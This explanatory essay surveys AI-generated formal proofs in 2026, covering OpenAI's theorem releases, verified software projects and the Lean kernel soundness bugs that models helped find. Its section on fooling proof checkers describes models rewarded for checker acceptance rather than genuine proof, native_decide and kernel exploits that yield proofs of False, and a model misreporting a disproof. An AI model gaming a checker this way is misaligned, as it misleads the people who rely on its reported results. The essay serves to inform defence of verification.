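A new theorem has no established proof to check against. OpenAI announced its best-known new theorem on 8 September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that an internal model proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that a flow that starts out smooth can break down. This settles one of the Millennium Prize problems, and OpenAI says the effort had begun only a week earlier. The announcement raised questions about credit because outside mathematicians had unpublished research on the problem. There is a separate dispute over the translation into a formal statement.

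In late October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in computer science about 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each with at most three variables. The hypothesis was that, in the worst case, the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the refutation came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

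Most of OpenAI's new results have had much less attention. On 6 October it released 722 papers, all from the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the papers fall into 372 families of results and that OpenAI tried the model on about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems it tried. Nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average amount of computing used at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

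The release included Lean versions of "many" of the proofs, and OpenAI said it would add more. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard says that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, which would be about 325 papers. He also counts 290 theorems with Lean code. This number can be lower because several papers in a family can concern the same theorem. For about 38 of the 290 theorems, the code leaves out the paper's main result.

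OpenAI warned that results without a formal version might have problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three papers for errors within 24 hours of releasing them. Buzzard attributes the withdrawals to a sign error and notes that none of the three had Lean code.

It is tempting to count that as a point for Lean, but three papers are too few. If errors were equally common with and without Lean code, three independent withdrawals would all fall among the 55% of papers without it with probability

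$$0.55^3 \approx 0.17$$

If the papers shared one mistake, the probability would be 0.55. Lean's checking is a better reason to trust the formalised results, because Lean rejects a step with the wrong sign if the code covers the theorem in question.

OpenAI had published a better organised set of results in August. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a file that lists twelve main theorems, with each theorem's name in the Lean code, its location and the axioms it uses. To compare the formal statements with the paper, a reader has to read twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

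Some mathematicians object to how AI companies obtain such results, even when the proofs are correct. In late September, an advisory group hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study asked AI companies to stop testing hard problems on private models, because laboratories could "outrun the rest of the field". OpenAI says it drew on the group's advice for the October release, but the model that wrote the papers was still private.

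Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician in Montreal, makes a different objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes theorems that Lean has checked, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". In his view, mathematicians come to know a result by trying to refute it and correcting their mental picture when they fail. They can learn from a Lean certificate that the result is true without doing that work. This is a good argument against treating a problem as finished on the day its proof is released, but not a reason to doubt the theorem.

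### Mathematicians' own papers

Models can also formalise a mathematician's work before it is published, so that an author who understands the argument can check whether it is right. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mitchell Taylor (2026) says that he took a Lean course in autumn 2025, missed several lectures and was probably the worst student in it. In February 2026 his collaborator Jaume de Dios Pont suggested trying language models on their papers. Within a month they had two joint papers formalised in Lean.

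Taylor estimates that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check with confidence that the models had formalised his papers correctly. He did not need to be able to write the proofs. Another collaborator, Lukas Liehr, had never used Lean before March 2026 and has since produced several million lines of it. A third, David Muñoz-Lahoz, took two months to build a library containing the core theory of Banach lattices, their research field. Colleagues can now use and extend the library.

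Taylor varies how much he leaves to the model. When he only wants to know quickly whether a theorem is correct, he uses autoformalisation, in which the model translates ordinary mathematics into Lean with little help. To explore the structure of a long proof or a whole research area, he guides the definitions and statements himself and lets the model do the rest. He still thinks people understand a theorem most deeply when they lead the formalisation themselves, because they have to find the best way to state it and the most efficient way to prove it.

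He first describes using Lean to set checkpoints within a paper. A paper of more than 100 pages on partial differential equations typically has five or six largely separate parts that must fit together at the end. Once Lean has checked one part, the authors can build on it and take bigger risks with the next, without worrying that an early mistake will surface months later.

More than a dozen mathematicians in Taylor's community have now verified papers in Lean. That is a small number, but in February the same work was "far from trivial" and produced very poor code. Taylor is an enthusiast, and his account covers people who chose to try this and had access to leading models.

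## What software have they verified?

Theorems about software take longer to state than Fermat's Last Theorem, and they depend on a description of the machine that runs the program. A claim that a model has "verified" some software therefore means little unless the reader knows what property was proved, about which program and for which machine. Keles (2026) makes this complaint in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, although he is very optimistic about the method. He writes that people use the label for many different things and that systems with that label can still have bugs.

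Three projects from the autumn of 2026 published enough detail to pin down what they proved. All three concern compiled programs, not source code.

### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

The largest project is by Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company. They undertook it because, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), AI can now easily find and exploit bugs in ordinary software, and defenders need a way to prove that code has none. The team took its theorems from existing fuzz tests.

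A fuzz test runs a program on many semi-random inputs and watches for crashes. Someone first writes a short function, the entry point, which receives a block of bytes and passes it to the library under test. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such tests continuously for more than a thousand open-source projects. A made-up example in C shows what they look for:

```
int read_item(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
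  if (size < 4) return 0;
  uint32_t n = read_u32(data);  // first four bytes, as a number
  if (n > size) return 0;
  return data[n];
}

int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  read_item(data, size);
  return 0;
}
```

The second function is the entry point, and the first has a bug. Input bytes are numbered 0 to `size - 1`, so if `n` equals `size`, the program reads one byte past the end. The comparison should be `>=`. A purely random input triggers the bug about once in four billion tries. Real fuzzers do better than chance because they keep and vary inputs that reach new parts of the code, but they still try only a sample. At a million inputs a second, a fuzzer would need about nine years to try every six-byte input.

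The theorem covers all inputs up to a size limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the method, which has four steps.

1. Compile the entry point and the library into one program for RISC-V, a processor design with an openly published instruction set.
2. Describe in Rocq how the processor and Linux behave.
3. State, as a property of the compiled program, the outcome that the fuzz test expects.
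4. Have Claude write a proof, which Rocq's kernel checks against that statement.

In simplified form, the statement for a program P is

$$\forall x,\quad |x| < 64\ \text{MB} \;\Rightarrow\; P \text{ exits normally on input } x$$

The program exits normally only if it does not crash, fail an assertion or make a memory-safety error, such as reading beyond the end of its input. Taken literally, the statement also rules out an endless loop.

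For the corrected version of `read_item`, the proof has three cases. If the input is shorter than four bytes, the function returns at once. If `n` is at least `size`, it returns at the second check. Otherwise `n` is less than `size`, so `data[n]` is inside the input. With the faulty comparison, the third case establishes only that `n` is at most `size`. Since `n` could then equal `size`, which would put `data[n]` outside the input, the proof cannot be completed until someone fixes the code.

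### What the 239 theorems cover

Claude proved theorems of this kind for 239 entry points in 123 libraries. Their strength depends on what each fuzz test checks. A test can include assertions, which stop the program if a condition is false. Suppose the test for a compression library compresses the input, decompresses the result and asserts that the output matches the original. The theorem then guarantees that compressing any input within the limit loses no data. But if the test for an image decoder has no assertions, a decoder that turned every file into a blank picture would satisfy the theorem. The postcondition that let a function always return 0 had the same weakness.

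However, using existing tests saved the team from inventing a property for each library and prevented Claude from picking easy ones. The figure of 239 counts only the targets Claude proved, and Anthropic is also publishing the specifications of those it could not prove.

The machine model further limits the theorems because it describes a single process with one thread and a fixed memory budget. It therefore excludes bugs that appear only when two threads change the same data at once. The program is also a static binary, which carries its own copy of all the library code it uses, including musl, a compact version of the standard C library. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's concession that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM" and load a different C library, glibc, when the program starts. Most people therefore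 run a different binary from the one Claude verified.

The guarantee also depends on the entry points, because an application can call functions that no fuzz test runs, or call the tested ones in a different order. EconoTimes writes that the guarantee "does not establish that the libraries have no other bugs".

Claude also patched bugs it found, some of which had gone undetected for years. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no code changes, which implies that other proofs are about patched code. Those proofs guarantee nothing for a user who still has the old version of the library.

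Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that Claude wrote 180 million lines for the 123 libraries. Keles writes of "a billion lines of Rocq" for a single project and links to Anthropic's post. Smith's figure is better to use because it is more exact and covers a stated set of libraries, while Keles mentions his in passing and doesn't explain what it counts. At 180 million lines, the proofs are about 14 times as long as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and average about 750,000 lines per entry point.

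Nobody could review that much text, but people need to read only the properties and the models of the processor and of Linux. Anthropic is publishing the trusted components that were not yet public and has invited others to check the work.

The work took a few weeks, according to Anthropic, while the seL4 proof took years. But the seL4 proof is of a much stronger property, since a program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing.

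### Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind tried to verify a stronger property for one piece of software, libsignal, the reference implementation of the encryption protocol behind the messaging app Signal. On 10 November 2026 it announced that its system AlphaProof Code had verified libsignal's core protections. The technical report, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), lists four properties: handshake secrecy, authentication, forward secrecy and post-compromise security.

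The protocol begins with a handshake called PQXDH, in which two people agree on a secret key even if they are never online at the same time. One leaves public keys on Signal's server. The other combines these with their own keys to compute a secret that the server cannot work out. Part of the secret comes from a method meant to resist quantum computers. Handshake secrecy means that only the two people learn the key, and authentication means that neither is dealing with an impostor.

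After the handshake, a procedure called the Triple Ratchet keeps changing the key. In a much simplified version, each phone holds a key $k_i$, computes the next one with a function $H$ that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and deletes the old one:

$$k_{i+1} = H(k_i)$$

A thief who copies $k_5$ from a phone can compute $k_6$ but cannot get back to $k_4$, so earlier messages stay secret. This is forward secrecy. The thief could still read everything that comes later. To prevent that, the phones regularly agree on a fresh secret $s$ and mix it in:

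$$k_{i+1} = H(k_i, s)$$

If the thief doesn't know $s$, they can't compute the new key. This property, called post-compromise security, lets a conversation become secure again after a theft.

A programming mistake can break any of these properties even if the protocol's design is sound. If the code fails to delete old keys, for example, forward secrecy is lost, and a proof about the protocol alone would not catch the mistake. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. The proofs cover machine code for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set found in most phones, which is closer than RISC-V to what Signal's users have.

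### What people specified and what the agents proved

In AlphaProof Code, one agent writes specifications in Lean under human guidance, and a team of prover agents then works autonomously to prove them. A formal description of AArch64 defines what each machine instruction does. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. This requirement stops an agent from swapping a hard theorem for an easier one, and Prove2Me's fixed statements serve the same purpose.

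The security proofs are of two kinds, symbolic and computational, which treat the attacker differently. A symbolic proof assumes perfect cryptography. It represents an encrypted message as a sealed term, enc(m, k), and gives the attacker one way to open it:

$$\text{dec}(\text{enc}(m, k), k) = m$$

The attacker may read, delay, replay or replace anything on the network, but learns nothing about m without k. Such a proof is good at finding flaws in the order and content of the messages, but it cannot detect a weakness in the cipher because it rests on the assumption that the cipher has none.

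In a computational proof, the attacker is any program with a realistic amount of computing time, and each cryptographic method has some small chance of failing. The proof typically bounds the attacker's chance of success against the whole protocol by a sum over its components:

$$\text{Adv}_{\text{protocol}} \;\le\; \text{Adv}_{\text{key exchange}} + \text{Adv}_{\text{cipher}} + \dots$$

Anyone who can break the protocol can also break one of its parts. This assumes much less than perfect cryptography, but nobody has proved that the parts are hard to break. Researchers believe they are because attempts to break them have failed.

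Neither kind of proof helps if spyware on the phone reads a message after the app has decrypted it.

### A test program, not the whole library

The verified binary is a small test program that uses libsignal to set up one-to-one sessions and exchange messages. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that this is not all of libsignal. The test program does not include group messaging or the Signal app, which has its own code for storing keys and displaying messages. Calling the library "unmodified" is still accurate, since the team did not rewrite it to make it easier to verify. The guarantee has the same kind of limit as Anthropic's, because it covers the library's functions only as one particular program calls them.

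DeepMind's own pages give different figures for the length of the proof. The summary of the announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million lines", while the technical report of the same day, which Kohli and Chaudhuri also signed, gives about 6.5 million. The technical report's figure is preferable because it is more specific and is consistent with "over three million". A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *グーグル、AIで暗号アプリ「Signal」の実装を数学的に証明 4週間で600万行超* (2026), gives more than six million lines, written in four weeks.

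Those lines rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and AArch64 description that have to be right without proof. As a share of the proof's length, that is

$$\frac{26{,}000}{6{,}500{,}000} = 0.4\%$$

The human task is larger than the percentage suggests. At 50 lines to a page, 26,000 lines fill more than 500 pages, and the reader has to notice both errors and omissions. The trusted base of Appel and colleagues was about a tenth as long.

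An AI agent also helped write the trusted text. The kernel cannot catch mistakes in that text, so the only safeguard is the judgement of the people who guide the agent and approve the result. The team also checked its method by putting old bugs back into the code to see whether the proofs would fail.

### A proof for ordinary PC processors

The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 worked on the platform that Anthropic and Theorem had left out. They began in mid-September 2026, and on 30 October they published what they believe is the first machine-checked proof covering a complete run of a Linux program built with glibc for 64-bit x86, the instruction set of most PCs and servers.

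This platform is much harder to reason about than RISC-V with musl. Leip gives the example of `strcmp`, a standard function that compares two pieces of text. In musl, compiled for RISC-V, it takes 14 instructions, 4 of them branches. Glibc has several versions and picks one to suit the processor. On the team's machine it chose hand-optimised assembly with 316 instructions and 45 jumps. Even for a very simple program, the proof had to cover that version, because glibc calls `strcmp` during startup. Before a plain C program reaches `main`, where the programmer's own code begins, glibc on x86 typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V.

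The theorem covers every run of one program, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits, including memory allocation, input and output. Every run that reaches `main` must end in a specified way. A run may instead get stuck or crash during start-up, but the theorem still limits what the program may have done by then, such as what it may have output. The theorem alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the program ever reaches `main`, since a program that always crashed during start-up within those limits would also satisfy it. In practice, one can run the program and see that it starts.

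The assumptions are that the processor matches the one in the team's development machine, that Linux does not refuse requests for memory, and that nothing outside the process interferes with it. The model covers only single-threaded, static programs, two limits it shares with Anthropic's.

Leip argues that people need to examine the checker, the model of the machine and the statement about each program, but not the proofs. The checker and the model need to be examined only once, he says, because the same model serves every later program, and the statements are much shorter than the proofs. The argument is sound as long as the model covers each new program. Verifying programs with threads, for example, would mean extending the model and reviewing it again.

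Zellic calls the release a research preview, and it contains proofs about only a few binaries. It shows that models guided by experts can handle a common platform, but it does not yet show that they can do so for a hundred libraries.

### Harmonic's work on C and hardware

Harmonic, whose prover Aristotle reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, has also verified C programs and hardware designs, which Keles cites as an early sign that such companies can produce economic value beyond mathematical proofs. Hardware suits verification because a manufacturer usually cannot correct a faulty circuit after making the chip. A typical theorem might be that an adder returns the right sum for every pair of inputs, or that two units never write to the same connection at once. Keles does not name the programs or circuits Harmonic has verified or the properties it has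 proved, so his remark is evidence that the company offers this kind of work, but not of how strong its guarantees are.

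## Can the proof checker be fooled?

A proof checker can be fooled in three ways. A proof may depend on a gap or an extra axiom that the reader overlooks. Code that comes with the proof may interfere with the proof assistant while it runs. Or the kernel may have a soundness bug and accept a step that its own logic forbids. Language models increase the concern because a model trained by reinforcement learning is rewarded when the checker accepts its proof, whether or not the proof is genuine.

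Attackers usually try to prove `False`, Lean's name for a statement that cannot be true, because every other statement follows from it. Suppose Lean has accepted both that a piece of text is empty and that it isn't. Since the text is empty, either the text is empty or Fermat's Last Theorem holds. But the text is not empty, so Fermat's Last Theorem holds.

### Gaps and added axioms

The most obvious gap is `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts it with a warning, and includes it when a user asks for the list of axioms behind a theorem. A developer can also declare an axiom or use a tactic that adds one. For example, because Lean's kernel calculates slowly, the tactic `native_decide` compiles a calculation to machine code, runs it, and adds an axiom stating that the answer is right. The proof then depends on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

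Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault that the security firm found in a Lean function while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The function extracts a slice of text. For a one-byte slice at an extremely large position, its logical definition gives empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original text. Ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the slice was empty, `native_decide` proved that it was not, and this contradiction yielded a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

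Lean's editor put check marks beside this proof, although the kernel had made no mistake. The trick was visible in the list of axioms, which included one from `native_decide` in addition to the three standard ones. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory fault about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

Such an axiom can end up in a proof without bad intent. In a reply to regehr (2026) on Mastodon, the user dpiponi described getting OpenAI's Codex to prove a standard theorem that involves enumerating cases. Codex used `native_decide`, so dpiponi had to trust Lean's runtime too, which dpiponi called "a whole new level of trust I don't have yet".

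### Code that runs during the check

Lean tactics are programs, and a project can define its own. Anyone who builds the project runs them. Buzzard writes on the Xena blog that AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files, so he put Anthropic's Fermat proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment, before trying to compile it.

Hostile code of this kind doesn't need a flaw in the kernel. De Moura (2026) points out in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that an attacker can modify the proof assistant's memory or write the files in which Lean stores compiled results. The defence is to export the proof and have a kernel in a separate process check it, as the tool `comparator` does.

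The line between interference and a kernel bug is not always clear. On 22 July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Only malicious code running in the same process could exploit it, and according to Lean's release notes (2026), such code already had "other, blunter, ways" to get bad proofs accepted. A more serious bug came to light the following week.

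### The disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that repeating a simple procedure on any positive whole number eventually gives 1. The procedure halves the number if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by three and adds one. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and it depended on no axioms, according to the security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026). Both Lean's kernel and the independent kernel nanoda accepted it.

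Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of `False` and reported the fault, which had nothing to do with Collatz sequences. It lay in the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types. An inductive type is a type defined by the ways of building its members. It is nested if its own members appear inside another type, as in this harmless example:

```
inductive Tree where
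  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

A tree here is a node that holds a list of trees. To work out the rules for induction over trees, the kernel replaces `List Tree` with an auxiliary type, a copy of the definition of lists made specially for trees. A type `Tagged A B` might store a `B` and use `A` only as a label, which makes `A` a phantom parameter. When the kernel made its auxiliary copy of such a type, `A` disappeared, and the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for `A`. An expression that made no sense in Lean's logic could therefore be accepted and lead to a proof of `False`.

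The part of Lean that reads ordinary source code does check that place, so a proof could exploit the bug only by using a metaprogram, a program that constructs Lean definitions, to send a bad definition straight to the kernel. Some people therefore suggested restricting metaprograms. De Moura calls this misguided, because the kernel must reject a bad definition no matter what produced it.

Nanoda did check the place that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated fault. When an expression picked a field out of a structure, nanoda did not verify the name of the structure's type. Jeremy Chen had reported this fault, and nanoda had a fix a week before Gopinathan's report, but the disproof had passed an older version. The disproof had the kind of expression that this version let through, in the place that Lean's kernel skipped. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot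 rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean's checkers, suggests another explanation, that models had just become strong enough to find such bugs.

De Moura's team pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report, and Lean's release notes (2026) date the repaired version to the same day, 28 July.

De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake, not a hole in Lean's theory. Results about the theory support him. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales 2026) describes a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner translates ordinary set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in the type theory would therefore also imply one in the extended set theory. These results do not show whether the kernel's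 code follows the theory.

### The search for more bugs

People were already using models to attack proof assistants before the Collatz case. In March 2026 a search with Claude Opus 4.6 produced seven proofs of `False` in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. However, Brossard lists every earlier version of Lean 4 as affected by the nested-type bug, so the bug was already there in March and the search did not find it.

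Between 22 July and 21 August, Lean's developers released fixes for eight soundness bugs. Lean's release notes (2026) for 10 August list five of them, including Hulin's and the Collatz bug, along with one further possible case. Proofs exploiting two of the five could also pass the official kernel when it ran in a separate process, so exporting a proof protected against those two only if another kernel checked it too.

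The other three came from Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used the company's internal models. They show how varied the faults in a kernel can be:

- The kernel often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by computation. Its test never wrongly says yes, but it can miss an equality. It may recognise that *a* equals *b* and *b* equals *c* without recognising that *a* equals *c*. To save time, the kernel stored its answers and combined them, so its answer about *a* and *c* depended on which questions it had met before. An OpenAI agent used this to make the kernel generate an induction rule that disagreed with its own computation rule.
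- The kernel has a function that decides whether an expression is a proposition. On some malformed expressions it answered "no" when it should have stopped with an error, and the kernel then skipped a safeguard.
- Lean counts the references to each object in memory, and the 32-bit counter could overflow. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could turn the resulting corruption into a proof of `False`.

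Lean's release notes (2026) for 21 August also describe a weakness outside Lean's own code. The official Linux version had been using an old release of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, and bugs in that release could, in rare cases, make Lean accept incorrect results.

AI systems helped find all eight soundness bugs. According to Lean's September release notes (2026), Selsam's last three all require a deliberately constructed input, so they matter to someone who checks proofs from an untrusted source but not to a developer who compiles only their own code. This is only partly reassuring for people who work with model-written proofs.

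### Does a second kernel help?

De Moura's answer to soundness bugs is to have several independently written kernels check the same exported proof. Suppose each of two kernels wrongly accepted one bad proof in a thousand, and their faults were unrelated. Both would then accept about one in a million:

$$\frac{1}{1000} \times \frac{1}{1000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

Rechecking a proof with an independent kernel works for accidental errors. Relying on it is too optimistic if a person or model is searching for a proof that defeats both kernels. One proof can exploit a different bug in each, as the Collatz disproof did. Brossard takes the disproof as evidence that independent rechecking was not enough. De Moura argues that rechecking still works, because the disproof needed two distinct bugs and an out-of-date version of nanoda.

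He is right about the Collatz case, but the August bug in recognising propositions is more awkward for his argument. The same bogus proof passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda without needing a second trick. Separate authors can make the same mistake, especially when implementing the same complicated rules.

A third kernel, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, would have helped in that case. It is written in Lean itself, and Lean's developers believe it did not have the proposition bug. It did have the nested-type bug, because Carneiro had ported that part from the official kernel. A current nanoda would have rejected the Collatz disproof, and lean4lean would probably have rejected the other proof, so checking with all three kernels should have stopped both.

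Carneiro also aims to prove a kernel correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that this work had already exposed one soundness bug. Carneiro's proof did not yet cover inductive types when the Collatz disproof appeared, but de Moura expects that finishing that part would have revealed the bug behind the disproof.

The Lean Kernel Arena tests different Lean kernels on a shared collection of valid and invalid proofs, including tests based on past bugs. One of these defines the natural numbers with a wrong rule for recursion. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, the nanoda kernel once accepted this definition. The kernel used correct built-in arithmetic for particular numbers but the wrong rule for variables, and this inconsistency allowed a proof of `False`.

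Not every wrong acceptance is dangerous. In an online discussion in January, Breitner and Hanson (2026) considered a test in which nanoda accepted a "theorem" whose statement was not a proposition. Nobody could prove `False` that way, but Breitner thought nanoda should still match the official kernel.

Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* reports that a recent version of nanoda rejects all 97 invalid test proofs and accepts 148 of the 150 valid ones. Refusing the other two may inconvenience a user but cannot make a false theorem look true. The tests cover only faults that somebody has thought of, so a perfect score doesn't rule out an unknown fault.

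The number of kernels is growing. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "evmlean"* describes one that runs on the Ethereum blockchain's virtual machine. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, December 2026) reports six kernel checks on a single submission to the online version of comparator.

### How much belongs in the kernel?

Paulson, who created Isabelle, thinks the real problem is how much Lean's kernel has to do. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he objects that Lean's logic takes too much as given. Its kernel has built-in rules for inductive types, while Isabelle derives those rules from a few simpler principles.

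The even numbers show how such a derivation works. One can define them inductively by saying that 0 is even and that n + 2 is even whenever n is. Instead of adding a rule for definitions like this, Isabelle can turn the definition into an operation on sets:

$$F(X) = \{0\} \cup \{n+2 : n \in X\}$$

Applying F repeatedly to the empty set gives {0}, then {0, 2}, then {0, 2, 4}, and so on. The even numbers are the smallest set that F leaves unchanged. Isabelle proves that such a set exists and that induction works on it, using only the basic rules in its kernel. If the code that builds these proofs has a bug, the proof fails instead of introducing a contradiction. Paulson calls this approach "honest toil", Bertrand Russell's phrase, as opposed to the "theft" of postulating what one wants.

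Lean's history supports him. According to the published version of *Lean4Lean*, nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its whole release history. Lean 4 extended the kernel for speed, adding large-number arithmetic, nested inductive types and built-in projections (which pick fields out of structures), and soundness bugs followed. All three additions were involved again in the summer of 2026. GMP does the large-number arithmetic, nested types allowed the Collatz disproof, and the proposition bug used a projection. Lean 3's record makes it look more reliable than it was, though, because nobody was attacking it with today's models.

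Paulson also dislikes the stored proofs that make independent checking possible. He compares them to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare doesn't work either. On 30 July he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. That is no longer a good argument, because nanoda rejects both of the proofs that OpenAI's agent built from the stored-answers bug, and de Moura says it also caught all the programming mistakes that Selsam had found earlier. But the people who ran these tests already knew about the bugs, so nanoda has yet to expose a forgery that had fooled anyone.

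One argument for a kernel that does more is that it can confirm a large multiplication by calculating, while a simpler kernel needs a proof of every step. Mathematics and Computation's *Formal proofs are not just deduction steps* (2016) calls it an old misconception that a formal proof consists only of elementary deductions. De Moura also values stored proofs because another process can check them independently of the code that produced them.

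Paulson recommends that users who care most about soundness choose HOL Light or HOL4, two proof assistants with very small kernels, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. He admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, more than those systems but far fewer than some others. His argument about where bugs come from is convincing, but moving away from Lean would take a lot of work. Hales puts Mathlib, Lean's main library, at nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines. Models may reduce that work. Josef Urban, whom Hales quotes, expects autoformalisation to become easy "regardless of which proof assistant is used".

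### Trusting a solver

Dafny and Verus require more trust than any of these kernels, because other programs can recheck the steps of a Lean proof but not a solver's answer that comes without a proof. The solver contains the search methods that Appel and colleagues wanted to keep out of the trusted base. If it gives up or reports a false counterexample, the programmer only loses time, but if it wrongly reports that there is no counterexample, the tool certifies a faulty program.

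The translation from code to logical conditions must also be right. If the translator omits the condition that an array index lies within the array, the solver may correctly prove every condition it receives even though the program can still read past the array's end. A second solver could catch a mistake by the first, but not this one, because it would receive the same incomplete conditions. Both languages also have an equivalent of `sorry`. A programmer or a model can write `assume`, and the tool accepts the condition that follows without proof.

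Hammers and the Rust verifier by Serbanuta and colleagues both leave the final check to a proof assistant's kernel, so users don't have to trust the solver. Users of the Rust verifier still have to trust its translation from Rust to Lean.

### How much the faults matter

No important theorem appears to have been overturned because of these bugs. The Collatz disproof lasted three days and was never accepted. A genuine proof is unlikely to depend on a kernel bug by accident, since the known exploits need strange definitions that ordinary mathematics doesn't use. The arena results support this, because the same nanoda that rejects the known forgeries accepts all of Mathlib and a large formal development on the Navier–Stokes equations.

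That speed makes a soundness bug less damaging than it might seem. Mathematicians may have to reread every paper that uses a standard lemma if someone finds an error in it, but after a kernel fix they can run the old proofs through the new kernel. For instance, Claude's agents finished their proof of Fermat's Last Theorem four days before the fixes of 21 August came out, which is a reason to recheck the proof but no particular reason to doubt it.

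The risk is greater where people act on a proof before anyone rechecks it. Brossard notes that governments use formal proofs as evidence when they certify security products at the highest levels. He argues that anyone who had used an affected version of Lean for this would have to recheck the proofs with a repaired kernel. He also worries that a malicious package could pass forged results to every project that depends on it. Both cases are hypothetical, but a forged proof would be more useful to an attacker in either of them than in pure mathematics.

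More bugs will probably turn up. "This is going to keep happening," de Moura wrote after the Collatz case, because AIs are so good at exploiting bugs. Eight bugs in a month suggest that the kernel had many undiscovered ones, and the quick fixes don't show how many are left. One kernel's acceptance of a model's proof is weaker evidence than its acceptance of a person's proof used to be. If several current kernels accept a proof and it uses no unexpected axioms, that is still very strong evidence that the formal statement is true.

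## Does the formal statement say what was meant?

A proof can pass every kernel and still prove the wrong theorem. Kevin Buzzard gives an example on the Xena blog. Someone who wants to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean might write something like this:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The statement is false, although it looks right and Lean compiles it, because `ℕ`, Lean's type of natural numbers, contains 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Requiring a, b and c to be greater than 0 fixes it.

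A false statement cannot be proved, so someone would probably notice this mistake when every proof attempt failed. The mistake could do more harm if a model were trying to settle an open conjecture, because the model could refute the faulty version with zero as a counterexample and report that it had disproved the conjecture.

A mistake that makes a statement too easy is harder to notice, because the proof succeeds. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the extreme value theorem, all of which compile. The theorem is that a continuous function on a compact set, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints, reaches a highest value somewhere. For a function f and a non-empty compact set K, that means

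$$\exists x \in K \;\; \forall y \in K:\; f(y) \le f(x)$$

The second version leaves out "non-empty". It is false, because an empty set has no point at which f could be highest. The third version swaps the first two symbols:

$$\forall y \in K \;\; \exists x \in K:\; f(y) \le f(x)$$

Now, for each point y, there only has to be some point x where f is at least as high, and x can be y itself. This is true of every function, continuous or not. A model could prove it in a line or two without showing that f has a maximum.

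Mathematicians usually say that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, without adding that the set must be nonempty. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, argue that a statement gets much of its meaning from unstated conventions like this one and from the surrounding text. A model given only the sentence has to guess both.

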